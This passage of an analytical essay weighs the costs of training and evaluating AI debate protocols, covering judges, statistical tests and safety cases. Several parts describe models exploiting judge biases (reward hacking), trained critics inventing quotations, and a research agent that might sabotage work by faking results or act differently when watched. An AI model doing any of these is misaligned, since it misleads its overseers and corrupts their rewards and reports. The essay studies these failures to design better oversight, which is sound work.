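In a stronger version of the cost objection, a person has to judge every rollout. At 15 minutes per debate, judging would take 25,600 hours for the small run and about two million hours for the large run, which is a year's work for roughly 1,000 people. With 100 people judging at once, each step of the large run would take over 20 hours.

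Kenton and colleagues agree that this is "hopelessly impractical", especially for AI agents whose attempts at a task can run to millions of tokens. They expect models to judge the debates, while people design the rules, audit the results and revise the rules. Each audit is an evaluation, so it may need only a few hundred debates, however many the training run contains.

Developers can also train the judge on human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed. Arnesen and colleagues trained GPT-4 Turbo on 851 debates and 760 consultancies that people had already judged in studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Before this training, the model was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. Afterwards, it was more accurate and its stated confidence was more reliable, even though roughly 10% of the human verdicts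 may have been wrong.

Those 1,611 verdicts were enough to train a judge that scored about 20,000 debates, or about 12 per human verdict. At 15 minutes each, 1,611 verdicts would take people about 400 hours, compared with 5,000 hours to judge all the debates. The researchers needed no new human verdicts for training, and the method would not have required more even for two million debates, provided the judge stayed accurate.

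Developers of ordinary chat models already train with partial human supervision. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used a training set of 164,000 response pairs, each with a preferred answer, and found that a reward model with only partial human supervision did about as well as one with full supervision.

Many projects reuse the same human judgements. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trained its judge on HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences, and on part of a larger collection of votes between chatbot answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used the same data for a different model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an existing open reward model, with no new human labels. However, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* added newly collected preference data.

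DeepSeek also used a model instead of people to prepare the training data for its helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs in which one response was clearly better. This took at least 264,000 judge calls before the main training used the reward model.

There are many more of these chat preferences than human verdicts on debates. A developer who wants to train debate on medical research or government policy can't simply reuse verdicts about short stories, and would probably have to pay specialists for new ones. The number of verdicts needed for such subjects is unknown.

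A judge's accuracy before training also doesn't reliably predict its accuracy later. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the best judge of creative writing agreed with 79% of the human votes on pairs of stories. The paper notes that this doesn't show how often people would agree with the judge about stories from a model trained to get favorable verdicts from it. Developers therefore need new human verdicts as the debaters change. Collecting 200 at each of ten points in a run would require 2,000 verdicts and take 500 hours, which is still a tiny fraction of two million hours.

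### Random errors and exploitable ones

A model can learn from rewards that are often wrong. If the judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, correct answers earn an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.3. Training therefore still moves the model in the right direction, but more slowly than it would with accurate rewards.

For example, if checking the arithmetic makes an answer five percentage points more likely to be correct, it raises the average reward from this judge by two points. If half of the 512 debates in one step include such a check, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about 4.4 points, which is too large to detect the benefit. Over 200 steps, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points, so the benefit becomes clear even if individual rewards and steps are inaccurate.

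This is why developers can manage with few votes per rollout. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* used one judgement per ordering of the two responses during training to save computing power. Kenton and colleagues' eight votes make each reward steadier, but a developer could spend the same money on more rollouts.

Training can even work despite some judge biases that would ruin an evaluation. For example, a lenient judge might accept 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If 80% of a model's answers are correct, the lenient judge accepts 82% of all its answers and the judge above accepts 62%, so an evaluator would reach very different conclusions. But both judges give correct answers an average reward 0.4 higher than wrong ones. Subtracting the group average from each reward removes the general leniency, so the model learns much the same thing from either judge.

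A judge's bias causes problems in training when the model can trigger it. Suppose a certain phrase makes the judge accept any answer, and the phrase appears in one response in 1,000. In an evaluation, it could change the result by at most 0.1 percentage points. In training, responses with the phrase get higher rewards than the others in their group, so the phrase becomes more common. If each step raises its odds by 5%, half of all responses will contain it after about 140 steps.

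Extra votes don't prevent this, and more debates make it worse because they give the model more chances to find the phrase and practise using it. A mistake that would stay rare in an evaluation can become the model's usual behaviour in training.

Kenton and colleagues found evidence that such tricks spread easily. When they trained on a fifth of their problems instead of all of them, training on the true answers carried over much less well to new problems, but the smaller set did much less harm to learning to please the judge. Their explanation is that a judge may make the same mistake on every question, while mathematical skills apply to particular kinds of problem. A few prompts that reveal a weakness in the judge could therefore affect the model's answers to all the other prompts.

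An opponent can help by pointing out tricks that might otherwise fool the judge. Arnesen and colleagues tested whether the arguments that won over their trained judge also worked on GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Across stages of training, success with the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, who argue without an opponent. The consultants seem to have learned what persuaded one particular judge, and the debaters more general ways to persuade.

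Asking the judge to compare two solutions without any arguments did not protect against exploitation as well as debate did. When Kenton and colleagues tried this, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than under plain RLAIF. In debate, the critic can also exploit the judge, so its arguments needed a word limit.

### Training compared with a 1,000-debate evaluation

The small training run uses about 100 times as many debates as a 1,000-debate evaluation, and the large run uses about 8,200 times as many. The difference in cost depends on how the evaluator and the developer use human verdicts.

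The table below prices every debate at 32 cents, the earlier illustrative figure for two reasoning debaters and a cheap reasoning judge. It assumes that each training run also needs 1,611 new human verdicts, the number used for Arnesen and colleagues' judge, at $4.50 and 15 minutes each. An evaluation with a model judge costs $1,220, including 200 such verdicts for calibration, and one with human judges costs $4,770. Of the published runs, only Arnesen and colleagues' used debate, so the rows for the others show what the same number of attempts would cost as debates.

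| Training run | Debates, compared with 1,000 | Cost, compared with a model-judged evaluation | Cost, compared with a human-judged evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues, 20,000 | 20 times | 11 times | 3 times |
| Small illustration, 102,400 | 100 times | 33 times | 8 times |
| *Knowing When to Ask*, 640,000 | 640 times | 170 times | 44 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 5.3 million | 5,300 times | 1,400 times | 360 times |
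| Khatri and colleagues, 5.7 million | 5,700 times | 1,500 times | 380 times |
| Large illustration, 8.2 million | 8,200 times | 2,200 times | 550 times |

The ratio of training to evaluation in human hours is the same in every row. The 1,611 verdicts for training take about 400 hours, which is eight times the 50 hours for the model-judged evaluation and 1.6 times the 250 hours for the human-judged one. If the developer also collected 2,000 fresh verdicts during the run, these ratios would rise to about 18 and 3.6. Labelling 164,000 examples would take far more time, while reusing an existing judge might take none.

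The costs are for a single run, and testing a training method properly takes several. They also leave out the computing power used to adjust the model, but developers who rent processors may still pay less per attempt than the table assumes. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an April 2026 rental price of $2.49 an hour for an H100, a common data-centre processor. Khatri and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training at 100,000 hours on H800s, a version of that processor. At the H100 price, this would cost about $249,000, or less than five cents per attempt, including the adjustments. *Glasseek* used 1,536 processor-hours for 12,800 attempts, which would be about 30 cents per attempt at the same price.

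Small models can be much cheaper. Suppose each debate uses 10,000 input tokens, 4,500 output tokens and 8,000 tokens to adjust the model, at illustrative prices of $0.12, $0.30 and $0.36 per million. Each debate would then cost about half a cent before judging, over half of it for the adjustments. All 102,400 debates in the small run would cost about $560, while the 1,611 human verdicts would cost $7,250. Training would then cost only about 1.7 times as much as an evaluation with human judges, which is close to the ratio of human verdicts used in each.

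## When an evaluation costs as much as training

The 1,000-debate evaluation in those comparisons measures a fairly common outcome for one version of one model, with debaters that haven't been trained to win. An evaluator who needs more than that can use as many debates as a training run. The prices below are the same as in the earlier illustrations: 32 cents for a model-judged debate, $30 for half an hour of a specialist's time, and about $40,000 for the small training run of 102,400 debates.

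### Ruling out rare failures

Suppose a company will release a model only if it gives dangerous advice less than once in 1,000 answers. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance that n unrelated answers contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The company therefore needs 2,995 debates without a failure, the same number that *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates for errors in reading financial documents. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that medical researchers apply it to complications they have not yet seen.

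A model's true failure rate has to be far below the limit for it to pass such a test reliably. In an example from *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), the limit is 1%, and a model with a true rate of 0.5% gets the 299 clean trials it needs to pass only 22% of the time. Even a model with a rate one-tenth of the limit would fail about a quarter of the time. If the test plan allows one failure, that second model passes 92% of the time, but the test needs about 4.7/p debates for a limit of p.

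Testing for 20 kinds of failure takes only about twice as many debates as testing for one, provided that every debate could reveal any of the 20. If the evaluator divides the 5% error rate equally among them, the number of debates needed to set a limit of 1 in 1,000 on each kind's failure rate rises from about 3,000 to 6,000.

The judge's mistakes matter far more. Suppose the judge flags 80% of failures and 5% of harmless answers. It then flags 5% of answers from a model that never fails and 5.075% from a model that fails once in 1,000 answers. Detecting this difference of 0.075 percentage points from the verdicts alone, with 80% power, takes 7.85 × 0.0475 / 0.00075², or about 660,000 debates. They would cost about $210,000, five times as much as the small training run.

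Even that figure assumes the evaluator knows the false-alarm rate exactly. If the rate is really 5.1%, the extra false alarms alone would look like more than one failure in 1,000. An evaluator who measures the rate on answers known to be harmless would need about 1.3 million debates on those answers and another 1.3 million on the model's own.

Having experts check only the answers the judge flags is much cheaper. Each debate then has a 0.08% chance of producing a confirmed failure, so about 3,750 debates give a 95% chance of catching at least one. The judge would flag about 190 answers, nearly all of them harmless. The debates would cost $1,200 and the checks $5,700.

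The experts' time makes up most of that bill, so a judge that flags fewer answers can save money even though it misses more failures. If it flagged only 60% of failures and 1% of harmless answers, the evaluator would need about 5,000 debates and 53 checks, which would cost about $3,200.

The table shows how these counts grow as the limit gets lower, for the judge that flags 80% of failures and 5% of harmless answers.

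| Highest acceptable rate | Perfect judge | Imperfect judge, experts check flagged answers | Imperfect judge, verdicts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 debates | 373 debates, 21 checks | 6,600 debates |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 debates | 3,750 debates, 190 checks | 660,000 debates |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 debates | 37,000 debates, 1,900 checks | 66 million debates |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 debates | 370,000 debates, 19,000 checks | 6.6 billion debates |

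With expert checks, a limit ten times lower needs ten times as many debates. With verdicts alone, it needs a hundred times as many.

Expert checks remove false alarms but don't find the failures the judge missed. If the judge flags only 40% of failures, the chance of catching at least one in 3,750 debates falls from 95% to 78%, and the evaluator has few real failures from which to estimate that rate. If debaters have found an argument that always hides a certain failure from the judge, running more debates won't reveal that failure.

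The evaluator can also try to make failures less rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a fixed set of prompts with a skilled search for failures. In an invented example, the search succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so one unsuccessful search cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If a dangerous model failed on 1 in 1,000 fixed prompts and a safe one on 1 in 2,000, the evaluator would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get as much evidence. A search that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones is much less useful, because even five unsuccessful attempts provide less evidence than one unsuccessful attempt with the better search. These rates are hard to measure, since the evaluator needs models already known to be dangerous or safe.

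When a failure takes several steps, testing each step separately can save thousands of runs. Suppose an agent would have to complete four steps in a row to cause harm, and the evaluator wants to show that a single attempt has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. Testing whole attempts takes 30,000 runs without a success. By a formula derived in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), starting the agent at each step eight times is enough if it fails all 32 tests, because the small chances at the four steps multiply.

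The saving shrinks when the agent can try again. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the agent fails ten tests at each of four steps. The risk then stays below 1% for up to 169 tries at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten tries if it keeps its progress. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no better at any step in real use than it was in the tests, which the tests can't confirm.

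Extrapolation is even cheaper. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) samples repeatedly from each of about 1,000 prompts to estimate how likely each is to produce a failure. It then extends the trend among the riskiest prompts to predict the highest probability of failure for any prompt in a deployment of 100,000 prompts. The forecasts were accurate for several kinds of behaviour, including giving out dangerous chemical information, but the method would miss a failure that doesn't follow the trend.

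### The error rate a safety case needs

Failures must be rarer when they can do more harm. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. They argue that debate training could keep the share of mistaken outputs below a bound, ε′, and that further training during deployment could keep it below a slightly higher bound, ε. They don't give a value for either bound.

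Instead, Buhl and colleagues relate ε to the number of actions the agent takes, the number of bad actions that sabotage would require, and how long the agent works before the developer retrains it. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions and sabotage requires ten bad ones. If its errors are independent and occur once in 1,000 actions, the probability that it makes ten or more is about 54%. If they occur a tenth as often, the probability falls to about one in nine million. These probabilities assume independence, so they would not apply to a model that coordinates its errors.

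Confirming a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 37,000 debates and 1,900 expert checks, costing about $68,000. The safety case doesn't rely on such a test, because an agent could behave well during evaluation and differently later. It instead derives the bounds from the training method, but doesn't specify how small the judges' systematic errors would have to be for the derivation to work.

### Debaters under pressure to win

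An evaluation that uses ordinary debaters can make debate look safer than it would be after training, because those debaters may not find the arguments that fool a judge. Training debaters for the evaluation would cost as much as any other training run. Arcadia Alignment tested a cheaper substitute, which generates many arguments and selects the ones that win.

The study used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles), and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which software can check each proof). Arcadia chose questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time. Each question uses up to 50,000 judged transcripts and costs about $500, so all 28 use up to 1.4 million transcripts and cost about $14,000. The small training run uses a fourteenth as many transcripts.

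Arcadia then simulated different amounts of pressure without generating anything new. In best-of-n selection, the proposer draws n solutions from the pool of 50 and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. If r is a solution's rank, with 50 the best, its chance of selection is:

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ

The top solution's chance of being selected rises from 2% when n is 1 to 18% when n is 10. The critic selects its critiques the same way, but prefers those that lower the proposer's score. Arcadia measured how often the selected solution was correct.

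When the proposer optimised against the judge alone, its accuracy on the ARC puzzles rose by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems its accuracy fell even though it won more often, a sign that it had found solutions that looked correct but weren't. Adding a critic reduced this effect on both the programming problems and the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and ARC but lowered it on Lean.

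These gains did not come just from generating more text. When Arcadia gave a proposer without a critic enough extra thinking to match the length of the longest debates, the proposer still did worse than debate on programming and ARC, but it did better on Lean.

Optimising the critic made no clear difference to accuracy overall. It helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the selected critiques more often worked out a specific input on which the program failed. On one of these problems, the program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a network. In the winning critique, the critic tried the formula on a network of one central point with two neighbours and claimed it gave 6 when the answer was 4. The correct answer is 5, so the judge accepted a false calculation as proof, although the critic was right that the formula was wrong.

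The study could not rule out a small benefit from optimising the critic, because weak selection changes too little to measure and strong selection puts most of the weight on a few samples. With n set to 10, the 50 solutions for a question carry only about as much information as ten equally weighted ones, so thousands of transcripts per question can still give a noisy result. The sample of ten questions per source is also small.

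Spending the money on more questions, with fewer transcripts each, would have been better for detecting small average effects. Without rebuttals, a question takes 2,550 calls and costs about $24, so the same $14,000 would cover nearly 600 questions. In a follow-up analysis posted with the study, averaging over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, but selecting the harshest added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. An evaluator could therefore pay for a few critiques and average over them without selecting the harshest.

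### Can untrained debaters stand in for trained ones?

Selection arguably shows the direction in which training would push. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, it raised the proposer's win rate by over 20 points, far more than one step of reinforcement learning would, and reproduced the familiar pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy. A debate format that does badly even under this mild pressure is a poor candidate for training, so the test can save the cost of a failed run.

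But selection only finds arguments that the model already produces. A trick that appears once in 1,000 responses has about a 5% chance of appearing in a pool of 50, while training can make it common. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues with a weakened judge, trained critics routinely invented quotations and accused the proposer of misreading the problem.

Telling a model to mislead the judge is an even weaker substitute. When Kenton and colleagues did this, some untrained proposers wrote that they were supposed to give a wrong answer, and critics agreed with obvious mistakes. After training, the proposers ignored the instruction and solved the problems about as well as the others, because correct solutions earned more reward. The first debates would have been very misleading about the later ones.

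The two studies also disagree about the critic. Arcadia Alignment found that an unoptimised critic was usually good enough, while Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics gave no improvement over RLAIF. Arcadia suggests that a better critic may only become necessary once the proposer has learned to beat the unoptimised one, and selecting from 50 solutions may not produce a proposer that can. This explanation seems plausible. If it is right, a reassuring result from untrained debaters should count for less than an alarming one.

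Training debaters once for $40,000 and reusing them in 50 evaluations would add $800 to each, less than the $1,220 that a model-judged evaluation already costs. Some evidence suggests that trained debaters stay useful for a while. Kenton and colleagues had proposers and critics from neighbouring stages of training play each other, and neither side seemed to gain much from further training after about 40% of the run.

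The evaluator can't reuse old critics indefinitely, though. Those contests covered only one task and one judge, and compared training stages only 5% of the run apart. A critic trained last year may not find the mistakes of a much stronger model, and if a developer trains a new proposer against the evaluator's critic, that proposer will have been trained to beat it. The evaluator should test the old critic on planted errors before each use, and keep it out of training.

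### Questions about training itself

Debates with one trained model cannot show whether debate training works better than RLAIF, however many are judged. Two runs of the same method can produce different models, so the evaluator needs enough training runs as well as enough debates.

Kenton and colleagues pooled three RLAIF runs that differed only in their random seeds, and four debate runs, three with different word limits and a fourth with a different prompt. Results varied about as much across the debate runs as across the RLAIF runs, which is some justification for pooling them. The upper benchmark came from a single run on the true answers, so the estimate of how much of the gap debate closed also depends on chance variation in that run.

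Seven runs can support only a limited conclusion. There are 35 ways to divide them into groups of four and three, so if the two methods were equally good, the chance that every debate run would do better than every RLAIF run would be 1 in 35, or 2.9%. Counting the opposite result, in which every RLAIF run does better, doubles this to 5.7%, just above the usual 5% limit. Testing each model on more problems wouldn't lower that figure, because it depends only on the number of runs in each group.

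The way the researchers measured peak accuracy may also have slightly favored debate. They picked each run's best point using the same answers they then used to calculate its accuracy, so good luck raised the figures for both methods. Debate stayed near its peak for longer, which gave it more chances of a lucky result. Testing the runs at their chosen points on new problems would remove this bias without any new training.

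The number of runs needed depends on how much their results vary. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.8 points, comparing four runs of one method with three of another has about an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. If the standard deviation is two points, the same comparison needs about 15 runs of each method. Fifteen debate runs of the small size use 1.5 million judged debates and cost about $490,000, not counting human verdicts.

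Larger differences show up in fewer runs, so the collapse of the judge's accuracy under RLAIF is much easier to detect than a two-point difference in peak accuracy. Researchers can study the collapse more cheaply by using a weaker judge or training on fewer problems. Kenton and colleagues found that models exploited a weaker judge sooner, and that training on a fifth of the problems also sped up the exploitation. Both shortcuts change the experiment, so a method that looks best under them still needs to be tested in at least a few full runs.

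### Testing every checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, called checkpoints, and may want to test all of them. With 1,000 debates for each of 50 checkpoints on five sets of tasks under four debate protocols, the total is:

1,000 × 50 × 5 × 4 = 1,000,000 debates

That is nearly ten times as many as the small training run, and costs $320,000. Most of these debates add precision that nobody needs. If the developer runs 100 debates in each of the 1,000 combinations, then 1,000 in each combination for the three most promising checkpoints, the total falls to 160,000 debates.

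If nothing has changed, 1,000 tests at the 5% level still give about 50 apparently significant results. Bonferroni's correction, which divides the 5% equally among the tests, prevents nearly all of these, but each test then needs about three times as many debates to keep 80% power.

Holm's method misses fewer real differences. It uses each test's p-value, which measures how surprising the result would be if there were no real difference. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, accepting results until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows more false findings in exchange for more real ones. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the results with the k smallest p-values. On average, no more than 5% of its findings should be false.

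Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.300. Under Bonferroni's correction, only the first is significant. Under Holm's method, only the first two are significant, because 0.020 is above the third limit of 0.0167. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, the first four are significant. A developer choosing which checkpoints to examine further can reasonably use the Benjamini-Hochberg method, since a false positive leads only to a second test. Holm's method is better for a claim the developer intends to publish or rely on for a release.

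The correction has to cover every comparison made, including unreported ones. In the ranking of nine models, Chandrahas corrected for all 36 possible pairs, because sorting the models implicitly compares every pair.

The highest score among many checkpoints tends to overstate that checkpoint's accuracy. At a true accuracy of 80%, each 1,000-debate estimate has a standard error of 1.3 points. If 50 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 2.8 points too high on average. Running another 1,000 debates with the chosen checkpoint on new questions removes this bias and costs $320.

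### Stopping early

An evaluator can use fewer debates by stopping once the answer is clear, but not by repeating an ordinary significance test until the result is significant, because each extra test raises the chance of a false finding. If the evaluator tests five times at equal intervals and stops at the first p-value below 5%, that chance is about 14%. With 20 tests, it is about 25%.

In a valid method, the evaluator decides in advance when to look at the results and what limit to apply each time. Pocock's 1977 design keeps the overall error rate at 5% over five looks by requiring a p-value below about 1.6% at each one. If the evaluation never stops early, it needs about 23% more debates than a single test at the end would. O'Brien and Fleming's design sets a very strict limit at the first look and relaxes it later, so it needs only about 3% more. An evaluator who wants to check the results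 after every debate can use a confidence sequence, which gives intervals that are wider but remain valid at all times.

Tests for rare failures have a simpler stopping rule. If the plan allows no failures, the evaluator can stop at the first confirmed one, because the model can no longer pass. With the earlier judge, the test of a model that fails once in 100 answers would end after about 125 debates on average, instead of running the full 3,750. But the evaluator can't ignore the failure and start counting again, because a model at the limit of 1 failure in 1,000 answers has a 5% chance of a clean run each time, and enough restarts would eventually produce one.

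### Labelling every item

For a large dataset, the number of debates needed to estimate a rate hardly depends on the dataset's size. With two million documents, 683 debates are enough to estimate, to within three percentage points, the share that the judge would accept. Those debates cost about $220, whereas labelling all two million documents at 32 cents each costs $640,000. Sampling saves much less on a short list, because the sample has to include much of the list. For 1,000 items, the same estimate takes 406 debates, and labelling every item takes only two and a half times as many.

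In labelling, the judge's error rate also determines how many documents are wrongly labelled. Suppose 1% of the two million documents are harmful, and the judge flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It correctly flags 16,000 documents, misses 4,000, and flags 99,000 harmless ones. Correcting the estimated share of harmful documents would not identify the 4,000 it missed.

Which errors matter more depends on what the labels are for. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that when labels serve as rewards, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. When a company uses labels to filter documents, wrongly discarding a document may matter very little.

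The best way to cut this cost is to use debate only on difficult items. The documents already exist, so there is no first answer to pay for, and a single critique provides most of the benefit of a longer debate on the code and logic tasks tested so far. At about nine cents for the critique and four for the votes, labelling all two million documents this way costs $260,000. If a single half-cent vote from a cheap judge settles about 90% of the documents and only the rest go to debate, the total falls to about $37,000. The company should also send a random sample of the settled documents to debate, because the cheap judge can be wrong even when it is confident.

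Some uses of debate need labels for as long as the agent is deployed. In the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, every answer and action during deployment goes through a debate, and the results help retrain the agent. Their example agent works for 12 hours on a task that would take people one to two weeks. If it takes 10,000 actions per task, ten tasks use about as many debates as the small training run. The debates for each task cost $3,200, which may still be less than the salaries of the researchers the agent replaces.

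The final research paper gets a stricter check, and the company uses it only if it passes all of several debates. If a true paper has a 95% chance of passing each debate and the results are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of passing ten. A false paper with a 20% chance of passing each debate would almost never pass ten, unless the same mistake fools the judge each time.

### What the money buys

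The advantage of training over evaluation is that it produces a different model. If the two-point gain that Kenton and colleagues measured carried over to a model that answers 100 million questions, the model would give two million more correct answers. At $40,000 for the training run, each additional correct answer would cost two cents. An evaluation may reveal that a model has learned to exploit its judge, but the developer still has to find a way to prevent it. The case for training is strongest where nobody has true labels, because an evaluation may then fail to reveal the problem.

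A developer who trains without evaluating can't tell whether the model has improved, because rewards also rise when a model learns to fool the judge. Evaluation is also the only option for a regulator or customer who can't retrain the model. Skipping a $1,220 evaluation would save the developer about 3% of the price of the small run, but could lead it to release a worse model than the one it started with.

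This argument works only if someone will act on the result. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts that finds no failures, where a dangerous model would fail on 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. If a company initially thought the two equally likely, the clean result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to about 43%. A company that would release the model at either probability has learned nothing it can use, and it could have worked this out before paying for the test.

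A small evaluation can be worth its cost before a large purchase. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. For the company with two million items, critiques add $180,000 to the total cost of labelling. A trial on 1,000 items would cost about $30,000, nearly all of it to pay specialists to establish the right answers.

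Debate brought no clear gain in two of the five pairings in that study. If the company takes this as a 40% chance that critiques won't help, and the trial would reliably detect that, the trial saves $72,000 on average, more than twice its cost. Five pairings are weak evidence for the 40% figure, but the trial would pay for itself at any probability above 17%. If the company has already decided to buy the critiques, the $30,000 is wasted.
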